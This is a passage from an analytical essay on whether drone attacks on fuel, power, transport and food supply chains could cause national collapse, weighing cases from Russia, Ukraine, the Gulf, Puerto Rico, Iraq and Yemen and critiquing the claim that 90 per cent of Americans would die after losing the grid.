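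Much of the harm fell on customers abroad, as in the pinch-point scenario. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had supplied 99 per cent of Pakistan's LNG imports and 53 per cent of India's. The National reports that India cut gas supplies to industry and that Pakistan introduced compressed working weeks.

By early August the world had lost more than 2.6 billion barrels of oil supply, Nasser said in Khaleej Times' *Aramco chief says Houthi attacks on Saudi had 'no material impact'* (2026). That is an average of about 17 million barrels a day since the war began. In March the IEA coordinated the release of 400 million barrels from emergency reserves, the largest release in its history, according to Daily Sabah's *Over 80 energy sites hit in Iran war, recovery to take time* (2026). That would have covered the average loss for about 24 days. Companies also drew on their own stocks, and consumers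 used less.

Nasser estimated that if the strait reopened immediately, refilling the world's stocks would take up to 18 months at 2.1 million barrels a day. That comes to about 1.15 billion barrels, less than half of the lost supply. Lower consumption and extra production elsewhere presumably made up the rest.

The attacks on water plants could have been more dangerous for people in the Gulf, because a city can last longer without petrol than without water. Strikes repeatedly hit a combined power and desalination plant in Kuwait, but ACLED's figures do not show how much water this cut off. Iran said an air strike on a desalination plant on Qeshm Island in March had disrupted the water supply to 30 villages. The United States and Israel denied responsibility.

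### Russia's petrol shortage

Ukraine's campaign against Russian refineries is the best evidence of what long-range drones can do to a country's fuel supply. In August 2025 attacks on ten plants disrupted at least 17 per cent of Russia's refining capacity, or 1.1 million barrels a day, according to BOE Report's *Russian oil refineries, terminals burn as Ukraine hits Putin’s war economy* (2025). *Kremlin mediassa myönnetään*, from the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset, reported that a record 38 per cent was out of use by October, mostly because of drones. Repairs were taking months, slowed by a lack of Western parts.

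Despite damage to its refineries, Russia produced 3.5 million tonnes of petrol in November 2025, more than it normally uses in that month. It could do this because it had spare refining capacity and because damaged plants can often run in part. The share of capacity out of use is therefore a poor guide to the size of a fuel shortage.

The campaign of autumn 2026 had a greater effect. By mid-November, strikes had disrupted or halted 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries, and the amount of crude they processed had fallen by 45 per cent since the end of October, according to MarineLink's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November*, which relays a Reuters report.

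That comparison starts from an unusually good week. Ukraine had eased its strikes for about two weeks in October, after President Trump announced an energy ceasefire. Russia was processing more than 700,000 tonnes a day by the end of that month and about 400,000 in mid-November. The average for November up to that point was above 500,000, only 5 to 10 per cent below September and October.

The same report may explain President Zelensky's claim that more than half of Russia's refining capacity was out of service. The refineries affected since late October made up about 54 per cent of the country's capacity, but some were still partly operating.

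Petrol was scarcer than these averages suggest. Russia produced 2.5 million tonnes of it in November, 24 per cent less per day than in October, according to another Reuters report, Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drone attacks slash Russian petrol production by 24%* (2026). November demand is normally at most 3.1 million tonnes, so production fell short by up to 600,000 tonnes. Russia imported 370,000 tonnes of motor fuel by sea, most of it petrol, and perhaps 130,000 tonnes of petrol from Belarus. Imports therefore covered most of the gap. The remaining shortfall of about 100,000 tonnes, or 3 per cent of demand, had to be met from stocks or by people driving less.

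The RAND analyst Michael Bonner estimates a much larger shortfall, 43 per cent, in UA.News' *A record gasoline shortage has emerged in Russia*. He puts production at 506,000 barrels a day and normal demand at 895,000. At about 8.5 barrels to the tonne, his demand figure nearly matches the one in the Reuters report, so the estimates differ on production. Bonner was probably estimating output at its lowest point rather than the average for the month.

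Drivers in at least 20 Russian regions faced shortages or restrictions on sales, and some filling stations ran out of fuel. The oil company Gazprom Neft limited customers to 60 litres per car at its ordinary stations, which is more than most tanks hold. Russia still produced more diesel than it used, and food and freight depend more on diesel because lorries and tractors run on it.

Ukraine's defence ministry says the more complex refinery equipment takes six to eight months to repair, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has reduced oil refining in Russia by 30%* (2026). The ministry has a reason to overstate repair times, but the slow repairs of 2025 suggest it may be right about some plants. Russia's petrol shortage therefore supports the persistence premise better than the drone damage to Ukraine's grid does. Refineries are full of flammable material, so a fire can do far more harm than the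 drone's small warhead.

A state with a large drone industry needed more than a year of strikes to cause this shortage, which led to rationing. Russia could still turn to foreign suppliers.

### Fuel deliveries in Ukraine

Ukraine has lost far more of its refining industry than Russia has. Russian attacks seriously damaged Ukraine's only working refinery in April 2022, and the plant probably closed for good in June 2025. Russia has also destroyed so many fuel depots that Ukraine cannot build up large reserves. Yet the attacks did not disrupt deliveries of petrol and diesel in the winter of 2025–26, according to OSW.

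Traders switched to imports in 2022. In 2025 they brought in 8.2 million tonnes of petrol and diesel, 8.3 per cent more than the year before. The largest supplier, a Polish company with refineries in Poland and Lithuania, accounted for only 28 per cent. Imports averaged about 22,500 tonnes a day, enough to fill roughly 900 road tankers. An attacker can destroy some tankers or trains, but stopping a flow divided among so many vehicles, routes and suppliers is very hard.

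Power cuts increased the need for fuel because people ran generators. In February 2026 fuel imports were almost 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. If diesel supplies had also failed, hospitals and water companies would have lost their backup power during the worst blackouts. A country with hostile neighbours or a single port might not have been able to import the extra fuel.

Stocks and imports also helped make up for lost gas production. Attacks in October 2025 temporarily cut Ukraine's gas production by 40 to 60 per cent, but production for the year fell by only about 7 per cent. Ukraine imported 6.3 billion cubic metres in 2025, and in March 2026 its storage was 16 per cent full, compared with 3.5 per cent a year earlier. Naftogaz, the state gas company, handled nearly all the imports and paid for most of the gas it bought with foreign grants and loans.

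### Railways and shipping

In the first days of March 2026, Russian forces struck Ukraine's railways about six times a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lights on, economy limping* (2026). One drone hit a moving passenger train and killed a person. The state railway company said locomotives and carriages had become a main target.

Ukraine's trains kept running and, with civilian flights suspended since 2022, carried evacuees, aid and Western weapons. The iron ore company Ferrexpo could no longer export through the Black Sea, but it was still sending its products to European customers by rail. It had cut production by 47 per cent in 2025 because its plants lacked electricity, so power limited this company more than transport did.

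Six strikes a day is about 180 a month, a heavy burden for repair crews. But a few days in March are not enough to show how well the railway would run over a year at that rate, and the number of strikes is a poor measure of how much freight arrived late or not at all.

Trains can sometimes switch to another line, but ships can change route more easily. After the Houthis began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, most large container lines sent their vessels around southern Africa. In the first two months of 2024, trade through the Suez Canal was about half what it had been a year earlier, according to the International Monetary Fund. The detour adds ten days or more to a voyage from Asia to northern Europe.

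A longer route also requires more ships. If a round trip takes 100 days instead of 80, a shipping line needs 25 per cent more vessels to deliver the same amount each week. The Houthis sharply raised freight rates between Asia and Europe by forcing ships onto the longer route, but the goods still arrived.

Ships cannot detour around the Strait of Hormuz, because it is the only way out of the Gulf by sea. Saudi Arabia could send part of its oil through the pipeline to the Red Sea, while Qatar had no comparable outlet for its gas. This probably explains why Saudi Arabia kept producing about 7 million barrels of oil a day for much of the war while Qatar's gas exports almost stopped. In July the Houthis announced a blockade of Saudi exports, which threatened the Red Sea route as well.

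### From farm to shop

Farmers grow food, processors turn it into products such as flour and packaged meat, and wholesalers and supermarkets collect these in warehouses. Lorries then take them to shops, often every day.

Each stage of the food supply chain needs electricity and fuel. Tractors and lorries burn diesel, while mills, milking machines and cold stores need power. Euromaidan Press reports that blackouts in Ukraine disabled ventilation on livestock farms and refrigeration further along the chain, and that agriculture shrank by 5.1 per cent in 2025. Shops also depend on payment and ordering systems. If card payments fail, customers without cash may be unable to buy food that is in stock. If ordering fails, warehouse staff do not know what to send.

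These failures take effect at different speeds. Fresh milk may spoil within a day or two of a power cut, while dry pasta keeps for months. A shortage of fertiliser might not reduce the food supply until the next harvest. By the spring of 2026 the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had raised the price of fertiliser around the world, and OSW warned that some small Ukrainian businesses might struggle to buy it.

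In September 2000, protesters in Britain blocked refineries and fuel depots for about a week. Many filling stations ran dry, and a supermarket chain warned the government that food would run short within days. The blockade ended before this happened, so it is not known how accurate the warning was.

### "Nine meals from anarchy"

The saying that society is nine meals (three days' food) from anarchy goes back to the American journalist Alfred Henry Lewis, who wrote a version of it in 1906. Lord Cameron of Dillington, who headed a British government agency for the countryside, helped to revive it in the 2000s, but neither man was reporting a measurement.

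The saying makes two claims, one about food stocks and one about how hungry people behave. The first is true only if deliveries stop completely, homes and shops together have no more than three days' food, and nobody shares or rations it.

How long a country could feed itself if deliveries stopped depends on all the food already there. In an invented example, a country of 10 million people has 70 million daily rations in homes, 30 million in shops and 100 million in warehouses. People eat 10 million rations a day, so the total of 200 million lasts 20 days. The result depends mainly on the assumed size of these stocks and how fast people eat them.

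| Situation | Usable stock (million rations) | Daily draw on stock (million rations) | Days until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries stop | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Deliveries stop and a quarter of the stock spoils | 150 | 10 | 15 |
| Deliveries stop and lorries cannot leave the warehouses | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Deliveries fall by 60 per cent | 200 | 6 | 33 |
| Deliveries fall by 60 per cent and people eat a fifth less | 200 | 4 | 50 |

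Food stocks last much longer if some deliveries continue. If 40 per cent of deliveries continue and people eat a fifth less, stocks last two and a half times as long as they would with no deliveries and normal consumption.

The average home in this country has seven days' food, but some families will have enough for two weeks and others for a single day, so serious hunger could begin well before the week is out. Panic buying widens this gap, because it moves food from shops to the people with the most money and storage space. For the poorest households, three days' food may be a fair or even generous estimate.

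Some countries keep public or compulsory food reserves. Switzerland requires companies to hold roughly three to four months' supply of staple foods, and Finland aims to have at least six months' supply of grain. Finland also advises households to keep enough food at home for three days, Sweden for a week and Germany for up to ten days. These are targets for particular foods or households, so they are not an exact measure of how long a whole country could eat. Grain also has to be milled and baked, which takes power.

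Britain gave up its strategic food stores in the 1990s and now relies mainly on companies to maintain its food supply. In *Just in Case*, a 2025 report for the National Preparedness Commission, the food policy researcher Tim Lang argued that the country was poorly prepared for a sudden interruption. He particularly criticised its dependence on a few large retailers and on frequent deliveries with little held in reserve.

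Aled Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Scoping Potential Routes to UK Civil Unrest via the Food System*, asked British food experts what might cause unrest over food. Most thought that distribution problems were a more likely cause over the next ten years than a national food shortage. If they are right, Britain would gain more from keeping its lorries moving and storing food close to where people live than from keeping a large grain reserve at a distant port.

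### How shortages pass between firms

An attack on one firm can reduce production at another that has no direct dealings with it. Economists study this with models in which each firm buys from some firms and sells to others.

The results depend heavily on how the model treats a missing input. Suppose a bakery spends 5 per cent of its costs on packaging and its supplier can deliver only half the usual amount. If the model assumes that the bakery cannot sell bread without packaging, output falls by 50 per cent. If it assumes that other inputs can partly replace packaging, and weights the shortage by packaging's share of costs, output falls by only 2.5 per cent. If the bakery has ten days' packaging in stock and the supplier recovers in eight days, the bakery loses no output.

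Christian Diem and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used tax records to reconstruct the trading links between companies in Hungary. They calculated how much of national production each company's failure would affect. For about one company in 3,000, it was roughly 23 per cent. Size alone did not explain which companies had this effect, because a small firm may make something that many others need.

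This is the closest equivalent to a cascade in a power grid, but it runs more slowly and people can intervene to stop it. A customer can look for another supplier or change the product, and a government can give scarce supplies to hospitals and food companies first. A model that allows for few of these responses will overestimate the damage from a short interruption.

Measured effects have been smaller. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Vasco Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) traces the disruption from Japan's 2011 earthquake to the suppliers and customers of firms in the disaster area, and then to firms further along the chain. It estimates that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by about half a percentage point over the following year. In Ukraine, where the attacks continued throughout 2025, industrial output fell by 2.4 per cent that year but the economy grew by 1.8 per cent.

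Neither country lost fuel, power and transport everywhere at once, so these cases cannot rule out a much larger effect. But they suggest that firms find ways around most of the gaps that such models identify.

### Few sites or many

Stein wants companies to reduce the risk from drones by spreading their capacity over many smaller sites. The attack on Abqaiq is evidence that this would limit the initial loss, since 18 drones could not have cut off so much oil if Saudi Arabia had processed it at a hundred plants.

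Russia is a harder case for his argument. It has 35 major refineries spread over a huge area, but Ukrainian drones targeted 16 of them in less than four weeks. Having many sites forces an attacker to use more drones. That would defeat a small group but may only delay a state that makes thousands of drones a month. Small sites are also harder to defend, because each needs its own sensors, guns and crews.

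How much consumers suffer depends on what is left after the country has used its alternatives:

shortage = lost supply − spare capacity − extra imports − withdrawals from stock − savings in use

Concentration mostly affects lost supply, while the other terms depend on a country's preparations and trading partners. Saudi Arabia could withstand losing half its oil production for a few days because it had spare capacity and full tanks. Ukraine could withstand losing its only refinery because its neighbours had refineries of their own. Pakistan was not under attack, but it ran short of gas because it bought nearly all its LNG from two countries that ship it through the same strait.

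These alternatives are least reliable when several systems fail together. Imported petrol is no help if filling stations have no electricity for their pumps, and food in warehouses won't reach shops if drivers can't get to work. To empty a country's shops for months, an attacker would have to stop most deliveries nearly everywhere and keep them stopped after the government had begun rationing. No drone campaign has come close to doing this. In Russia, where drones have damaged the fuel supply more than in any other country, imports had reduced a 20 per cent shortfall in petrol to about 3 per cent by the end of November 2026.

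## From lost services to the collapse of a society

A long shortage of power or fuel leads to national collapse only if people and governments stop coping with it. Most of the evidence about this comes from places that lost power for reasons other than robot swarms, such as storms or bombing by aircraft.

### How a power failure reaches other services

When the power goes off, lifts and electric trains stop at once. Most home heating does too, because even a gas boiler needs electricity for its pump and controls. Other services keep going for a while on batteries, generators or stored water. The times in the table are rough and vary widely between countries.

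| Service | Usual backup | How long it lasts | What runs short next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop payments | Cash | A few days | Banknotes, since cash machines need power |
| Mobile phones | Batteries at the masts | A few hours | Generators and diesel |
| Sewage | Spare room in pipes and tanks | Hours to a day | Mobile pumps |
| Tap water | Tanks and water towers | Hours to two days | Power for pumps, then treatment chemicals |
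| Hospitals | Generators | One to several days | Diesel, then water, medicines and rested staff |

These services also fail because of one another. If a sewage pumping station stops for long enough, sewage overflows into streets or rivers, and a town downstream may take its drinking water from the same river. Repair crews need phones to find out where to go.

Most generators burn diesel, so they can all run out of fuel at the same time. Suppose ten hospitals each keep three days' fuel and buy it from the same depot. If the depot has no power to load its tankers, all ten lose their backup supply on the fourth day, even though each had a sensible plan.

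Short, rotating power cuts do much less harm than one long blackout. A phone mast with a four-hour battery can keep working through six four-hour cuts in a week if the battery recharges in between, but a single 24-hour cut would put it out of service for 20 hours. Rationing power this way therefore protects other services as well as the grid.

Even so, rationing can exhaust the backups. In January 2026 relief agencies told Reuters that unpredictable outages in Ukraine were disrupting water supplies and medical care, and that they were running low on generators, according to the Bulgarian outlet Darik News. Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, reported that 21 medical facilities in Kyiv had generators and 11 hospitals had solar panels by December.

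Thomas Petermann and colleagues wrote one of the most thorough studies of a long blackout, *What Happens During a Blackout* (2011), for the German parliament. They imagined several German states losing power for weeks and concluded that within days the authorities could no longer keep the population supplied with essentials. They judged that even mobilising every available resource could only soften the catastrophe. The study is a serious argument for the premise of social failure, but it is a reasoned scenario rather than a record of what people did.

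### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

A far more extreme prediction is that losing the power grid for a year would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans. It comes from the debate over electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above a country. Such a pulse could damage electronics and power equipment over a huge area.

Congress had set up a commission to study the threat of electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack, and its chairman, William Graham, presented a new report to a House committee on 10 July 2008. Roscoe Bartlett, the Maryland congressman who had pushed for the commission, told Graham about William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which Bartlett had read before publication. In the novel, 90 per cent of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham answered, "We think that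 is in the correct range", according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

Graham added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure. The surviving 10 per cent would be 30 million people, and he thought that was probably about as many as a basically rural economy could support. He cited no calculation of deaths in his answer.

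Others then repeated the figure with more confidence. Pry (2014) told Congress in a written statement that an EMP attack or a severe solar storm could kill nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two-thirds or 90 per cent, and credited the commission's 2008 report. Yet at the hearing where Graham presented that report, the figure came from Bartlett's account of the novel.

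Pry had worked on the commission's staff, but Militarist Monitor's list of its nine members includes neither him nor Woolsey. Lowell Wood, who was a member, said more vaguely that a year without power would kill "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes him in defence of the claim. Ninety per cent of 300 million is 270 million, so the low end of Wood's range is several times smaller, although he also said that most Americans would die. Bartlett later put the figure at 80 per cent for a large solar storm, according to Inside Defense, and estimates that vary this much are probably guesses.

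For 90 per cent to die, almost the whole country would have to stay without power for most of a year. Other countries would have to send little help, and the survivors would have to fail to move food or clean water to most of the population. All of this would have to happen even though people had months to adapt.

Graham's reasoning about a rural economy does not supply these steps. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but the land could have fed more. Wood compared the country after an attack with the 1880s, when it already had 50 million people or more. American farmers now harvest close to 400 million tonnes of maize a year, and about 70 million tonnes would feed 330 million people who ate nothing else. A harvest without fuel or fertiliser would be much smaller, and most of the grain is far from the big cities. The danger is therefore more that people could not get food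 to where it was needed than that the country would have none.

Defenders of the claim can reply that losing electricity would be worse than never having had it. Americans in the 1880s had horses, wells, hand tools and the skill to use them, and few Americans have these now. The defenders are right, and this is a good reason to expect many deaths, but it does not support any particular death toll.

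Published criticism has focused on the physics. In The Space Review, Yousaf Butt argued that the small nuclear weapon a terrorist group might obtain would produce a much weaker pulse in long power lines than the often-cited large Soviet test. Defenders of the commission published a rebuttal in the same journal, objecting to his description of the commission's finding as "overblown". Neither side's argument about the strength of the pulse is evidence of how many people would die if the grid failed.

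The figure would not apply to drones even if it were right about EMP. Graham pointed out that the 2003 blackout ended within two days because protective equipment worked and nothing was damaged. He feared that a pulse would destroy that equipment everywhere at once. Drones destroy only what they hit, and much of the equipment that a cascade shuts down can return to service.

### Deaths in Puerto Rico, Texas and Iraq

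Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut off power to the whole island of about 3.3 million people. Crews needed about 11 months to reconnect the last homes. In *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Nishant Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households and found that the average household spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage between the storm and the end of the year. Most Puerto Ricans therefore lacked at least one essential service for months, as people would in a national collapse.

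Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria, because doctors had mostly recorded only deaths that the storm caused directly. Researchers instead estimated excess deaths, the number above that expected without the storm. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico* (Santos-Burgoa et al., 2018) compared death records with those of earlier years and allowed for the many people who had left the island. It estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018, and the government adopted this figure.

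Two other estimates are well known. Kishore's team extrapolated from its survey to 4,645 deaths by the end of 2017, but the sample contained so few deaths that the true figure could have been from about 800 to 8,500. Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard (2018) used death records and found 1,139 for roughly the same months. The estimate of 2,975 is probably the best of the three, since it is based on recorded deaths, allows for migration and covers a longer period. Kishore's survey is more useful on causes. The team attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

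A toll of 2,975 among 3.3 million people is 0.09 per cent of the population. The same share of a country of 330 million would be about 300,000 deaths. If 90 per cent died, the toll would be 297 million, about a thousand times as many.

Puerto Rico is a poor guide to what would happen in a country without help, because the rest of the United States was intact. The federal government sent workers, fuel, food and generators, and well over 100,000 people moved away. If most of the United States lost power, no intact mainland could help, and no foreign country could provide as much help per person. Deaths might also rise sharply once stocks of food or clean water ran out. But even if the lack of help made the death rate ten times Puerto Rico's, it would be 0.9 per cent.

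Cold can kill within days. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in temperatures far below freezing, and about half the state's population lost running water for a time. The state counted 246 deaths, about two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. At least 19 people died of carbon monoxide poisoning, mostly while trying to keep warm or generate electricity. Peter Aldhous and colleagues at BuzzFeed News compared the state's death records with those of earlier years and estimated about 700 excess deaths.

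Iraq is a harsher test because it had much less outside help. American-led bombing in January and February 1991 cut its electricity output to a few per cent of normal. Water pumps and sewage plants stopped, raw sewage flowed into rivers that people drank from, and diarrhoeal disease spread. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues (1992), in *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq*, estimated that 46,900 more children than usual died between January and August 1991.

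The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte (1993) estimated that poor health conditions after the war killed about 111,000 people of all ages in 1991. That is about 0.6 per cent of Iraq's 18 million people, seven times Puerto Rico's share. These deaths cannot be attributed to power cuts alone, because Iraq was also under sanctions and went through a civil war that spring. The estimate may also be too high. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli (2017) argue that later surveys show no major rise in Iraqi child deaths after 1990.

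| Case | Estimated deaths | Share of the population | Same share of 330 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | 700 | 0.002 per cent | 8,000 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | 0.09 per cent | 300,000 |
| Iraq, 1991 | 111,000 | 0.6 per cent | 2 million |
| The 90 per cent claim | | 90 per cent | 297 million |

The Iraqi state survived as well. It lost control of most provinces to uprisings in March 1991, but recovered them within weeks and restored part of the power supply within months. It also kept distributing the monthly food rations it had introduced soon after sanctions began. Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years.

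### Ukraine's civilians

The winter of 2025–26 was Ukraine's coldest since 2010. Attacks on heating plants left many people without heat or hot water for weeks while temperatures fell below −20°C, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). Power cuts stopped the water supply in tall buildings, disrupted healthcare, closed schools and drove some people from their homes. In the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter are exposing Ukraine’s civilians* (2026), monitors who visited hospitals and warming tents in the worst-hit areas described the hardship as extreme.

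People who could not use the stairs suffered most. A separate UN commission collected testimony from 255 people who lived through the winter. Some older people had stayed in unheated flats during air raids because they were afraid of getting stuck in a lift, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Commission of Inquiry* (2026). A 74-year-old woman on the 18th floor of a Kyiv block told the commission she had lain there cold and hungry, without medicine or help, according to Népszava's *Menekülnek az iskolások a militarista oktatás és a lelki bántások elől* (2026).

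The number of deaths caused by the outages is unclear. Kyiv's city administration said in March it had recorded no deaths from cold caused by power or heating cuts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026). But Népszava writes that Ukrainian authorities told the UN commission of several deaths that they linked to the cold.

Part of the difference may come from how doctors record deaths. Michele Heisler of the campaign group Physicians for Human Rights told the Kyiv Independent that cold narrows blood vessels and makes blood more likely to clot. A person may then die of a heart attack or a stroke, and the risk can last up to 23 days after the cold spell. Suppose 3,000 people normally die in a city each month, and a cold month without heating raises this by a tenth. The cold would have killed 300 people, possibly without being mentioned on any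 of their death certificates.

From 20 December to 18 January, 1,103 people in Ukraine sought emergency care for frostbite or hypothermia, and hospitals admitted 1,016 of them, according to health ministry figures in Magyar Nemzet's *Ezernél is több ukrán lakos került kórházba a fagy miatt* (2026). That is about one person in 30,000. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026) counts 1,272 civilians killed from December to May, but they died in the fighting and bombardment rather than from lost services.

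If outages had killed the same share of people as in Puerto Rico, Ukraine would have had about 27,000 excess deaths. Researchers should be able to detect a rise of that size once they can compare full death records with those of earlier winters. They would still have to separate the effect of the outages from the war's other effects on health.

The hardship returned in the autumn. *Kyiv is not ready for this* (Doluda, 2026) reports that by November 2026 people in Kyiv feared for their heating, sewage and food supplies as well as their electricity. The UN Human Rights Office had warned in June that Ukraine could not fully restore its generating capacity before the next winter.

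### Panic and mutual aid

Many collapse scenarios assume people will turn on one another within days. Sociologists have looked for this behaviour after earthquakes, floods and fires since the 1950s and have seldom found it. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found disaster sociology in the United States, defined panic as flight without regard for others and concluded that it was rare. People usually look for their relatives first, and neighbours carry out many of the rescues before officials arrive.

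False expectations of disorder can also do harm. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) argues that exaggerated reports of lawlessness after Hurricane Katrina encouraged officials to treat New Orleans as a war zone. They moved police from rescue work to guarding property while people were still waiting for help.

Most of the disasters in this research were local and brief, and the victims could expect help from outside. Sharing food with a neighbour is easier when a delivery is due in a few days than when nobody knows whether one will come. The research is therefore good evidence about the first week but weaker evidence about the sixth month.

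Behaviour in blackouts also depends on what a city was like before. New York stayed largely calm in the blackouts of 1965 and 2003. During a blackout of about a day in July 1977, looters damaged more than 1,600 shops and the police arrested more than 3,000 people. The city was then in a financial crisis with high unemployment. Even so, the looting did not stop the city from functioning once the power returned.

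Ukrainians have mostly adapted in practical ways, such as by generating their own electricity. By March 2026 small generators, solar panels and batteries in private hands supplied perhaps 5–6 gigawatts, or 20 to 25 per cent of winter demand, according to an estimate by the energy company DTEK in Kyiv Post. A reporter for the paper saw whole blocks of shops and restaurants in Kyiv running on their own generators. A generator makes a household less dependent on the grid but more dependent on fuel, and people without savings can't easily buy one.

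### Bombing and surrender

Between the world wars, many air strategists expected that bombing cities would quickly break civilians' will to fight. After 1945, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official inquiry, interviewed thousands of Germans and Japanese. In Germany, morale and trust in the leadership fell, but people kept working as long as they had workplaces and materials. The heaviest bombing did not lower morale much more than moderate bombing. The survey attributed people's continued work partly to the police state's power over them, so demoralized civilians may have had no way to stop the war.

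The survey also judged, however, that Germany's electricity supply was vulnerable and that early, concentrated attacks on it would have seriously damaged war production. The Allies never made it a main target. The survey's findings therefore offer more support for cutting off power to stop factories than for doing so to make civilians give up.

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape contrasts punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will give in, with denial, which persuades a government that its military plan cannot succeed. After comparing air campaigns from the First World War to Iraq in 1991, he concludes that punishment rarely works. States accept great suffering over issues such as territory, and civilians tend to blame the attacker or withdraw from politics rather than rise against their own leaders.

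Kosovo is the usual counterexample. NATO struck Serbia's power system in May 1999, and President Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms in early June. Stephen Hosmer (2001), in a study for RAND, argued that he gave in largely because he expected heavier bombing of the country's infrastructure and feared for his hold on power. But Russia had also stopped supporting him, and NATO was discussing a ground invasion, so it is hard to know how much the blackouts mattered.

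Ukraine so far fits Pape's argument. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of President Zelensky's office, said in February 2026 that Russia had been counting on mass protests about blackouts and that there were none, according to Kyiv Post. He works for the government that such protests would have threatened, and martial law restricts public gatherings. But thousands of Ukrainians defied that restriction in July 2025 to protest against a law weakening anti-corruption agencies, so people evidently could protest in large numbers when they were angry enough with their own leaders.

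Ukrainians have held small protests over electricity. In February about 20 people blocked a road in Odesa, according to the Russian outlet News.ru, citing a Ukrainian report. On 6 November residents of Kyiv's Vynohradar district also blocked a road. One said her building had been without power for four days, with no lifts or heating. The protesters left once electricians had gone back to work, h.ua reports. They wanted the state to repair the grid faster, which suggests they still thought it could.

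Bombing could force a government to surrender without causing its society to collapse. A government that gives in may keep its ministries, police and engineers, and services can recover if the attacks then stop.

### Where services and authority fail together

These cases mostly concern states that could still pay staff and enforce decisions. A weak state may lose that ability when it loses electricity, or may have lost it already.

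Yemen is the clearest recent example. After civil war broke out and a Saudi-led coalition began bombing in 2015, two rival governments divided the country. From 2016, most public employees in large areas went without regular pay. Water pumps lacked power and fuel, rubbish and sewage accumulated, and many clinics closed. By the end of 2017, Yemen had about a million suspected cases of cholera, which spreads through dirty water.

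In a report for the UN Development Programme, Taylor Hanna, David Bohl and Jonathan Moyer (2021) estimated that the war in Yemen would have caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021. They attributed about 60 per cent of these, or 226,000, to indirect causes such as hunger and disease. These indirect deaths, spread over seven years, equal about 0.75 per cent of Yemen's population of 30 million.

Much of Yemen arguably met the definition of national collapse used here, since people went without essential services for months and neither government could restore them. But the collapse came from a civil war, a blockade and failing public finances as well as from damage to equipment. An attacker would need fewer drones to make things worse in such a state, and it would be harder to show that the drones had caused the collapse.

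A struggling state can survive a long blackout. In March 2019 most of Venezuela lost power for several days after years of economic decline. Looters emptied hundreds of shops in Maracaibo, the second-largest city, and patients died in hospitals without working generators. The government survived even though a rival claimed the presidency. It kept the army's loyalty, and power returned before shortages had lasted long.

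The probability of social failure therefore depends heavily on the country. The cases give little reason to expect a state with working institutions to collapse within weeks, even in severe conditions. But a campaign much weaker than Russia's might be enough to cause collapse in a state that already cannot pay its police or water engineers.

### Food without industry

If a shortage lasted for more than a season, hunger would replace dirty water and cold as the main danger. David Denkenberger and colleagues have studied a much more severe case, in which the whole world loses its electricity and industry. Farmers would have little fuel, fertiliser or pesticide, and many tractors and irrigation pumps would stop.

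In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues estimate how much less the world's farms would produce with fewer inputs. They trained a statistical model on current harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and on the inputs farmers use, then reduced those inputs. In the first year, when farmers could still ration existing stocks, modelled harvests fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. In later years they fall by 35 to 48 per cent. The losses are largest where farming is intensive, such as in much of Europe, and smaller in most of Africa.

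A 48 per cent loss of harvests need not leave half the world without food. *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (Cassidy and colleagues, 2013) estimates that people eat only about 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly. Animals eat 36 per cent and return about 4 per cent of all crop calories as meat, milk and eggs, while the remaining 9 per cent goes to fuel and other uses. People therefore receive about 59 calories for every 100 grown. If harvests fell to 52 calories and people ate all of them, they would have 88 per cent as much food as now.

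Earlier work by Denkenberger's group suggests that survivors might manage the rest by wasting less, farming more land with hand tools and animals, running vehicles on gas made from wood, and fitting ships with sails. None of this has been tried across a whole country. The calculation also assumes that people share the food and can move it, which a failed state could not organise. It is best read as evidence that mass starvation would not be physically inevitable.

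A single country under drone attack would be better off, because farms and factories elsewhere would still be working. Its greatest difficulty would be getting imports past the attacks and distributing them.

### The threshold of one million deaths

Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions. At Puerto Rico's death rate, a collapse in a country of 330 million would kill fewer than a million people. At Iraq's rate, it would kill about 2 million, but all in one country. In a country of 40 million, deaths would reach a million only if 2.5 per cent of the population died, about four times the Iraqi share.

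A national collapse would count as a global catastrophe only if it killed people abroad, most likely through food shortages. The United States supplies roughly a third of the world's maize exports, and if those exports stopped, prices would rise everywhere. Rich importers could outbid poor ones, so people in poor countries might starve even if drones never attacked them.

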